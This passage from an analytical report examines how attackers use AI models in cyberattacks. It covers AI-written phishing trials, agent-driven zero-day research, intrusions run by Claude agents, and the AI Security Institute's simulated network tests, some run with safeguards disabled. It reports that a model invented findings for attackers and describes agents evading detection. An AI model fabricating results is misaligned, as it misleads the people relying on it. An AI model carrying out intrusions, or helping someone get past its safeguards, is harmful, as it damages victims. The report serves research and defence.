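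Unlike malware that was only written by AI, malware that uses a model while it runs stops working properly if it can't reach the model, and an AI company can block its key. PROMPTSPY's developers prepared for this by building in a way to send infected phones a new key. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware, and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

### GTG-10007's search for unknown flaws

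Finding a new software flaw usually takes an expert many hours of reading code and testing guesses, most of which turn out to be wrong. When an AI agent does the testing, failed guesses take up little human effort, and the agent can keep working overnight.

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, ran a research programme of this kind around the clock. Its agents took apart the software inside network appliances, the devices that connect and protect an organisation's network. They looked for possible flaws, wrote exploits for them and tested these on copies of the products in the group's laboratory. If an exploit failed, they revised it and tried again.

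People chose the products, built the workflows and the laboratory, and decided what to do with the results. Anthropic says that two of the operators were students. One of them had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the whole programme to two undergraduates, which makes the group sound more amateurish than it may have been.

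One of the workflows produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many were real, how many were new to the vendor or how many the group could use. The evidence is better for the group's separate research on a major security product that companies install to detect intruders, in which it found several previously unknown flaws and confirmed them in its laboratory. The group also had working exploits for several families of appliances.

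The group tried to break into the same kinds of appliances at government organisations in several countries. Anthropic does not say whether any of the newly found flaws let the group into a victim's network. The programme shows that agents can keep a small group supplied with promising leads and some working exploits, but it provides little evidence of what those exploits achieved.

### The first AI-developed zero-day

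In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based program for managing computers. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Several well-known criminal actors were planning to use the exploit against many organisations at once.

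Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, although it did not think the model was Gemini. The code was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score for the flaw. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

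Google's other argument is based on the type of flaw. The program's developer had added an exception to the second check because of a mistaken assumption about what the program could trust. Traditional testing tools mostly look for crashes and mishandled input, and this flaw involved neither. A language model might well find this sort of flaw because it can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code allows, but human researchers find such flaws too.

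Google said the group behind the exploit had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation", according to The Next Web. Google told the vendor about the flaw and thinks this "may have prevented" the attack, though some outlets reported without qualification that it did.

GTG-50029, the hacktivist with the stolen keys, had more success that spring. Anthropic says this person used Claude to write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs websites, and tested it in a practice environment Claude had helped build. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude or the hacktivist found the flaw. Google's "first" is only the first case Google had identified, and others may have gone unnoticed.

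### What the zero-day counts show

Attackers seem to be using more zero-days, as might be expected if AI is making them easier to find. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, define a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a fix was publicly available. They counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 (about eight a month) in 2025. Otto reports that Google counted 11 a month earlier in 2026, and then 22 in August.

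Such a large jump is probably not just luck. If zero-days turned up independently at an average rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But they don't turn up independently, because a single attack may combine several flaws. Charrier and colleagues note that combinations of three or more flaws raised the 2025 count for phones.

Even if the rise is real, the counts don't show that AI caused it, because they record that someone exploited a flaw but not who found it or how. In 2025 Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups, and such companies were selling exploits long before AI could help find them. The counts also include only detected and disclosed cases, so better detection would raise them even if attackers did nothing new.

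Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws. According to a news article about that research (Greig, 2026), Google attributed the rise in exploited flaws during 2026 to the rapid use of dangerous flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". That would fit exploit_agent, which worked from published fixes.

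The published totals don't fit this explanation very well. Google counted 127 exploited flaws of all kinds in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase from 10.6 to 17.6 a month. If the figure of 11 zero-days a month held from January to July, the average for the eight months was:

(7 × 11 + 22) ÷ 8 = 12.4

That is 4.9 a month more than in 2025, so zero-days would account for about 70% of the overall increase of 7.0. Google may have counted differently across its reports, which would explain the mismatch. Until it publishes comparable figures, the August peak and the statement about a flood don't show how much zero-days contributed.

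AI can also raise the number of exploited flaws without attackers using it, because attackers can work from any public disclosure, including those of flaws found by researchers' AI. An AI research agent made by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, which sells remote access products. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the seventh day. Greig also reports that public disclosures of flaws of all kinds rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August.

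### Exploits that do not work

AI also produces many bad exploits. On 21 October 2026, vendors released fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work and were probably AI-generated.

The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of how many usable ones attackers have. Still, if 300 people publish exploits and 5% of them work, attackers have 15 to choose from and need only one. North Korea's APT45 sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that this gave APT45 a larger and more reliable collection of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. GTG-10007's agents used a test machine to discard failed exploits in private, but an attacker without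 one has to try them on a victim, where each failure is another chance to get caught.

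## Contact with victims: phishing, impersonation and extortion

The attack on Marlow Kitchens depends on people at two points, when the accounts clerk has to open the attachment and later when the directors have to decide whether to pay. Other gangs phone an employee or invite one to a video meeting. Attackers can't practise this contact in private, as they can with malware, because a clumsy message may alert the victim.

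AI can write text for a person to use, hold the conversation itself, or run a whole campaign, including sending the messages and checking who responded. Most of the research is about the first of these.

### How well AI-written phishing works

Most phishing emails are identical messages sent to many people. Spear phishing uses a message tailored to one recipient, which used to require a person to research each victim.

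*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether AI can do this tailoring. It tested 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany during the university's regular phishing training. When a web search for an employee's email address found public information, AI models read up to five of the pages, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible fake sender and wrote an email. A senior security researcher did the same by hand for 100 randomly chosen people, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The remaining staff got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and one by AI.

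| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

AI made no difference to the generic emails. It did much better when it personalised them, but the human researcher did more than twice as well. The human result comes from only 99 emails, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 33%, though even 16% is well above the AI's rate.

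Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost tripled the click rate. Everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, but most people who got a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 staff who did have such information, and their click rate was about 5.9%. The rate for the AI's personalised emails was 10.4%, or 1.8 times as high.

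The AI's main advantage was that it was faster and cheaper. Each email took it about 45 seconds and cost less than three cents. The researcher took about 7 minutes per email, and would have needed some 386 hours to write to all 3,310 people in the AI group. The researcher's emails had a click rate of 24.2%, compared with 10.4% for the AI's, so each click took about 29 minutes of the researcher's work or about 7 minutes of computer time.

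The benefit of a better email depends on how many the gang sends. If it emails ten people at Marlow and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 34% with a generic email (at a 4% click rate), 65% with one personalised by AI (10%) and 94% with one personalised by a skilled person (24%). If the gang emails all 300 employees, somebody will almost certainly click on even the generic email, but somebody is also more likely to report it. Good writing therefore matters most to attackers who want to send few messages and stay unnoticed. A click alone is usually not enough, because the victim still has to enter a password or run a program.

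A smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that 54% of recipients clicked on emails by the experts, 54% on fully automated ones, 56% on AI emails that a person had helped with and 12% on a control email. But the study divided only 101 people among these four groups, so one person could change a group's result by about four percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

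The click rates are also much higher than in Braunschweig, probably because of what the participants expected. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers told recruits they would get targeted marketing emails, whereas the Braunschweig staff had received a warning about phishing tests a week before the first emails. Click rates are therefore comparable only within a study.

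Older trials also disagree about how AI-written phishing emails compare with human-written ones. According to Czybik and colleagues, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an experiment with 112 people, found click rates of up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological manipulation techniques. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which covered about 9,000 university employees, AI roughly matched human writers.

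All of these experiments used models much weaker than those available in late 2026. The Braunschweig emails came from models small enough to run on one graphics card, and Czybik and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The gap between AI and a skilled writer may have narrowed or disappeared since then.

### When personal details help

More information about a victim did not always make the AI's emails better. In Braunschweig, about 6% of the staff with the longest profiles clicked on a personalised email, compared with more than 12% of those with shorter profiles. The models paraphrased more when they had a lot of material, and relied less on the few facts that would have made a message feel personal. People with a large public presence may also be more careful with email, although they were not clearly less likely to click on the generic messages.

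Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The most basic emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. Each added level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the first level to the fourth (1.28³ ≈ 2.1).

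The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and they only said what they would do, so the survey can't predict real clicks. Their explanations are more useful, and they show that details matching someone's role and routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague details made it suspicious. Marlow's clerk might trust an email that mentions a real timber order, but she would suspect one that thanked her for work on a project she had never heard of.

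### From drafting to running a campaign

Attackers use AI to research victims and to write messages to them. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, had given Gemini a target's biography and asked it for a persona or scenario that would get the target to respond. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. Another attacker used Gemini to search for email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of them. These cases count as advisory use because the model supplied information or text.

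Google also describes "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation over several messages before the attacker sends anything harmful. This could save attackers a lot of time, because winning somebody's trust may take weeks. However, the cases Google names involve research and preparation, and it doesn't describe a model holding such a conversation by itself in any of them.

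Anthropic says GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, used AI workflows to send phishing emails and then detect which computers the group had compromised. Anthropic does not say how many emails were sent or what share worked, so it isn't clear whether the automated campaign fooled more people than a manual one would have.

### Why one count of phishing can fall while others rise

Google says that attackers increasingly use AI for phishing messages. Yet in the 832-account study, phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its commentary on the study, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), says it had previously seen attackers use AI to improve their phishing. The fall may not mean that they have since moved on to other things.

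But the two findings are about different groups of attackers. Guru and colleagues studied people banned from using Claude, most of whom had misused a programming tool. A security firm sees the attacks on its customers, whichever model the attackers used. Criminals who, like the Braunschweig researchers, wrote their emails with downloadable models on their own machines would not appear in any AI company's records.

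The number of people using AI for phishing may still have grown, because the fall, like the study's other changes, could be in the share of accounts. Neither the share nor the number would show how many emails the attackers sent, since an attacker who automates a campaign may send ten emails or ten thousand from one account.

Many phishing emails are also too ordinary for an AI company to recognise as misuse. A request for a program that locks files and hides from antivirus software is hard to mistake for honest work, but a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid timber invoice looks the same whether it comes from Marlow's real supplier or from the gang. The similarity helps explain why an AI company might miss phishers, but it can't explain a fall unless something changed during the year. For example, phishers may have learned to leave the suspicious parts out of their requests.

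Security firms have trouble counting AI phishing as well, because an email rarely shows whether AI wrote it. Google notes that AI removes the bad grammar that used to give phishing away, but some criminals have always written well. The university's commercial spam filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it.

The volume of phishing can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) tracks emails linked to Tycoon2FA, a criminal phishing service. These emails averaged 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 and had fallen to about 8% of that by the end of June 2026, after an operation to disrupt the service. AI could be writing a growing share of phishing emails even while the total falls.

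Some attackers have probably found easier ways in. Most break-ins by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates started with stolen login details, although the attackers also used phishing and phone calls. But an 8.6% fall in one company's records is very weak evidence that phishers in general are losing interest in AI.

### Calls and video meetings

Phone attacks can work very well without AI. In 2026 a hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people from Odido, a Dutch telecoms company, after phoning a customer support agent and capturing the agent's login details on a fake web page. The security researcher Troy Hunt described the method as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page." Whittaker (2026) writes in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* that Dutch police released a reconstruction of the call with the hacker's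 real voice, hoping that somebody would recognise it.

Many callers pose as someone in a particular job, such as IT support, and don't need to sound like a specific person. *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who pose as IT support, get into executives' accounts and steal data for extortion. An executive at a large company may never have spoken to the help-desk staff, so a cloned voice would add little. Cloning is more useful when the caller claims to be someone the victim knows, such as the managing director.

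A North Korean group used impersonation against an employee of a financial technology company. *UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes Mandiant's investigation of the break-in. The attackers wrote to the victim from a cryptocurrency executive's hijacked account, built some trust and arranged a video meeting. The victim reported seeing what appeared to be a deepfake (a fake video made with AI) of the head of another cryptocurrency company on the call. The attackers faked a sound problem and persuaded the victim to run "troubleshooting" commands, which infected the computer. Mandiant later identified seven families of malware on it.

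The intrusion was real, but Mandiant could not recover evidence that the video came from an AI model. Even if it did, the video was only one part of the deception. The hijacked account made the first message credible. The invented sound problem gave the victim a reason to run the commands, and may also have spared the attackers from faking a long conversation.

Surveys suggest that deepfake attempts are common. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports research by Gartner in which 41% of chief information security officers had faced AI deepfake attacks in the past year. That figure counts attacks whether or not they gave anyone access to a network. Victims also may not be able to tell a cloned voice from a good impression. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how people judge AI voices in realistic phone scams.

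### Ransom demands

Before the Conti gang set a ransom, its researchers looked up the victim's earnings and insurance in business databases. A gang that has stolen a company's files can instead have a model read the company's accounts, as GTG-2002 did. People can't read everything stolen in a large theft. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. A model can search a collection that size for bank balances, insurance policies or embarrassing contracts.

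A gang can collect more if it knows what each victim can afford. Suppose it has ten victims, five of whom would pay up to $100,000 and five up to $400,000. Asking everyone for $100,000 would bring in $1 million, and asking everyone for $400,000 would bring in $2 million, because only the richer five would pay. With a separate price for each victim, the gang could collect $2.5 million. But Conti already based many of its demands on revenue, so the gain over what an experienced gang collects would be smaller.

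The files show what Marlow can afford more reliably than what its directors are willing to pay. The directors may refuse because they have good backups or don't believe the gang will delete the contracts. The gang can tailor its threat to change their minds, for example by naming the customers who would be angriest about a leak. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often threaten to release data belonging to a software supplier's customers as well as the supplier's own. Accurate details also prove that the gang has the files. If the model invents a document, as Claude sometimes invented findings for GTG-1002, the directors have a reason to doubt the rest of the threat.

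Anthropic describes how Claude set the prices and wrote the notes in the GTG-2002 case, but not any bargaining that followed. Its cases also do not show that victims pay more when AI tailors the demand. GTG-50020 tried to get money for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, but Anthropic does not report that anyone paid.

Researchers would need to know what similar victims paid after tailored and ordinary demands to measure the effect. Comparing average payments would not be enough, because gangs that use AI may also choose richer victims. If AI lets a gang extort more companies at once, its income could rise while each victim pays less.

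## Inside the network: movement, data theft and speed

The gang can only threaten to publish Marlow's contracts if somebody has found and copied them. At Conti, the offensive team did this by hand, working through a victim's machines. Few of the attackers in the 832-account study had AI do any of this work, but several of the intrusions that Anthropic described in September 2026 show what can happen when attackers do.

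### Why a live network is different

A ransomware writer can decide in advance what the program should do, but an intruder in Marlow's network can't plan a route because each step depends on what he found in the one before. He doesn't know which machine holds the payroll or how the company's old stock program works. He can't get into the payroll server until he finds the technician's password, and he can't know that the contracts are somewhere else until he is on that server. A wrong guess may alert Marlow's staff.

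Advisory use is slowest in this part of an attack. Suppose the work takes 200 commands, and each time the intruder needs two minutes to copy the output into a chatbot, read the advice and type the next command:

200 × 2 minutes = 6 hours 40 minutes

An agent that needs ten seconds per command would take:

200 × 10 seconds = 33 minutes

Copying from a chat window matters much less during preparation. A ransomware writer who copies out ten versions of a program loses 20 minutes on a job that may take days.

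An agent can also draw on some knowledge of many kinds of software, which helps in an unfamiliar network. Anthropic argues that AI makes different systems "trivial to understand and adjust to", so companies can no longer rely on obscurity to protect them. If only one retired technician ever understood Marlow's stock program, a human intruder might give up on it, but a model could read its files and work out where the customer records are. "Trivial" is probably too strong, given how often Claude overstated its findings when GTG-1002 used it.

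GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, used AI for this kind of step-by-step work. Once the group was inside a network, the AI listed the machines, collected credentials and data, sent the data to the group's servers, and used the credentials to reach the next machine. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also reached a retailer's production systems and showed that it could change them. Anthropic does not say how much of each break-in the AI handled.

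### Three hours from a stolen token

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50014, started one break-in with a single stolen developer token, a string of characters that lets its holder into a service without a password. Roughly three hours later, they had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment, the rented servers and storage it ran on. In another case, at a company that makes business software, they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

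Anthropic doesn't estimate how long a skilled person would have needed with the same token, so the three hours don't measure how much time AI saved. If the token had wide permissions, the takeover might have been quick for anyone. The figure also excludes the time spent finding the token, and these affiliates searched for stolen credentials on a very large scale.

An intrusion that takes three hours is still a serious problem for the victim, whatever the reason for its speed. If an intruder starts at two in the morning and has control by five, a security team that reads the overnight alerts at nine can only limit the damage.

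The affiliate that took data from about 200 customers of one software supplier later copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Tokens that still work can let an attacker into those companies' accounts, so one theft can lead to dozens more.

AI agents did nearly all the work in that case. Anthropic does not say what it counted, as with the 80 to 90 percent figure for GTG-1002. It also does not say whether a person approved the move from the supplier to its customers, which multiplied the number of victims.

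In other break-ins, the affiliates took a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say that they copied the records. After breaking into an energy company, they claimed that they could control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes, but they had an interest in frightening the company.

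### One hacktivist and 42 targets

Anthropic counted 42 tracked targets in the campaign by GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking hacktivist. The targets included political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42.

If the hacktivist worked forty hours a week during the month-long campaign, the time available for each target was:

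160 hours ÷ 42 = 3.8 hours

That would be very little for someone working by hand, especially since the hacktivist was also writing a lot of new software with Claude's help.

The hacktivist ran a framework that managed several agents. Some examined the targets before and after getting past the login page, while others reviewed code. Agents also checked findings from different AI models. GTG-1002's operators had to check findings themselves, so if agents can do this reliably, one person can supervise many more intrusions. Anthropic does not report how many false findings the agents caught.

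The stolen data totaled between 12 and 26 gigabytes. It included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data, and student applications, some from minors. Agents collected about 140,000 records from one platform for managing political campaigns, including people's political opinions.

The success rate of one in three is hard to compare with GTG-1002's rate of about one in seven. GTG-1002 went after banks, large technology companies and government agencies, which are probably harder to break into than a political party's website. "Internal access" could also mean anything from one account to a whole network. And the hacktivist's exploit for WordPress worked on at least four victims' sites, so some of the break-ins may have needed little new work.

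### Searching the stolen data

Once the data is on the attackers' own computers, their mistakes are hidden from Marlow again. If a model misreads a contract, no alarm goes off, and the gang can have it read the contract again.

Reading used to limit how many victims one person could handle. Suppose the gang copies 60,000 files from Marlow, and one member opens a file every 20 seconds:

60,000 × 20 seconds = 333 hours

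That is more than eight working weeks for a single victim. If a model picks out the 200 most promising files, the same person can look through them in 67 minutes.

The real saving is smaller, because a sensible criminal would not open every file. Gangs could already search for words such as "payroll" or "insurance", but a word search finds only files that contain the chosen words. A model can respond to a vaguer request, such as finding anything the directors would not want their customers to see, and may turn up a letter about faulty cupboards that contains none of the expected words. So AI probably helps gangs miss fewer useful files as well as read faster.

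GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. These files included more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies, all taken from a government technology authority in North Africa. The group also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It recovered the design, parts list, suppliers and details of an unannounced product, which are worth much more to a spy service than the raw files.

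Analysis of stolen data can also lead to new victims. GTG-20006, an espionage group, combined guest records from hotel management systems with data from individual guests' devices to choose further targets, particularly people connected with Ukraine.

GTG-50029, a hacktivist, turned stolen data into a search engine for exposing private individuals. The hacktivist combined the newly stolen material with tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches, including national health identifiers and data from the justice system. Visitors to a set of dark-web sites could then search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. Anthropic says one person created the whole platform, and calls it one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted software engineering used for a mass attack on privacy.

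Some of this needs no AI once the software exists, since an ordinary database can match identity numbers and phone numbers. AI's main contribution was writing the programs that cleaned and combined the records. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates ran a similar service that made several stolen French datasets searchable, including one with about 400,000 telecoms customers.

Mistakes in this work may go unnoticed. An attacker can open a document that a model has flagged and check it, but will probably never learn about an important one the model missed. In a search engine like GTG-50029's, a false match could expose someone with no connection to the movement, and the attacker has little reason to correct it.

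### The UK's simulated networks

Reports of real cases don't compare AI with human attackers, and they leave out most of the failures. Tests are better in both respects, and AISI ran several on simulated networks in 2026.

In April the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full takeover takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial equipment, where it got stuck in the ordinary office part.

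OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones, again on a network without active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos Preview then solved both networks, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

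| Network | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
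| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra counts only runs that finished. With ten runs each, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones could be luck. The Zero Energy results are much more reliable. A model with an 80% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07), so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in that network is probably higher than 80%.

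The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also faster and cheaper, with a median run of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier networks. An agent needs these abilities in an unfamiliar network, where a prepared list of steps soon stops being useful.

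AISI had already revised its estimate of how fast AI cyber capability is growing. It measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by how long a human expert would take to do them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026.

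### What the test conditions imply

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore doesn't show that a customer could do the same with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker would need to get past the safeguards or use another model.

Downloadable models are one alternative, because users can remove their safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an evaluation in which recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. But AISI warned that its finding does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps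 in ability.

A misconfigured router gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended, which makes the test less informative about how a model gets into a well-protected company. The extra access matters less for judging what a model can do once inside. Real attackers often start with some access too, and most of the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusions began with stolen credentials. But nobody knows whether the models would have succeeded from the intended starting position.

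In another respect, Zero Energy was harder than many real networks. It followed many recommended security practices, while a company like Marlow may have servers that nobody has updated for years and old passwords stored in files. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed credentials. Attackers may therefore not need to find new flaws in many real networks.

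AISI said its results also support rating both Astra models "Critical" for cyber abilities under OpenAI's own risk ratings. One way a model can meet that rating is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. A hardened target has strong security controls, but the definition doesn't require people who detect intruders and respond.

### When somebody is watching

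The lack of such a team is the biggest difference between AISI's tests and an attack on a well-defended company. The April tests did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alerts, so the models had no reason to avoid detection. Zero Energy had automated protection, but nobody followed up on what it detected.

In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found the agent frameworks behind them fast, thorough and cheap to run, but easy to detect. It warned that they may become harder to detect if their developers start to prioritise stealth.

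An intruder who sets off more alarms is easier to stop only if somebody responds quickly. Suppose each command has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm. A person who issues 400 commands over a week has a 33% chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). An agent that issues 2,000 in three hours has an 86% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). If Marlow's staff respond within half an hour, they will probably catch the agent before it finishes. If they respond the next morning, the agent will already have taken the payroll, but they may still stop the person, whose intrusion lasts a week.

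*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, comes closer to this problem because some of its tasks involve avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges in network attack, software flaws and evasion at least once. On longer scenarios, which require a model to carry out a whole attack and recover from failures, its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A real intruder may not get a second attempt, so solving an evasion task at least once is a much weaker result than evading a security team every time.

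In April the AI Security Institute said it planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. For now, the best evidence about a defended network comes from Hugging Face, which detected OpenAI's agents but did not stop them from getting administrative access to several groups of servers.

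## Whether attackers still need skill

At Conti, the coders, testers, intruders and negotiators each needed to be skilled at their own jobs. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It cited a hacktivist, several criminals and a Russian espionage operator who had each sustained a campaign against many victims. A year earlier, it said, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators.

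The argument goes like this:

1. AI models hold the knowledge that an attack requires.
2. Agents can apply that knowledge to live systems, so the attacker doesn't have to.
3. Anyone can download the scaffolding that turns a model into a team of agents.
4. Small or unskilled groups can therefore do what once took a skilled team.

The claim that AI helps small groups of attackers needs different evidence from the claim that it helps unskilled ones. If three experts can do the work of twenty, AI has saved them labour, but a beginner who can now break into Marlow Kitchens thanks to AI has gained an ability he lacked.

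The argument also leaves out what attackers need besides technical knowledge. An agent may get the beginner into Marlow's payroll, but he still has to hide his identity and collect the ransom without getting caught. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, who searched 1.8 million phone apps for credentials, carelessly exposed the address of their server.

Unskilled attackers existed long before AI. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier describes "script kiddies", who attacked systems using other people's tools without understanding them. As such tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier expects AI to increase that number much further, though he adds that skilled users still get better results from AI systems. The important question is therefore how much more a beginner can do with AI than with existing ready-made tools.

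### Beginners with a chatbot

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. The research organisation RAND ran the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Both groups attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks ending in a complete break-in.

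AI made little measurable difference in the trial. Nearly all participants failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant.

A gap of 18 points can easily arise by chance in a small group. Suppose 12 of 40 novices finish without AI and 19 of 40 finish with it. If AI made no difference, a gap that big would still turn up roughly one time in ten. The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out a useful effect.

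AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or enough encouragement to carry on. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. Refusals slowed people down. Models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of that group had to follow up three or more times.

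The trial is evidence that novices need more than access to a model's knowledge. They still have to ask the chatbot useful questions, recognise good answers and follow them correctly.

### The same tasks with an agent

An agent takes over much of that work. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on the trial's challenges, using two models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

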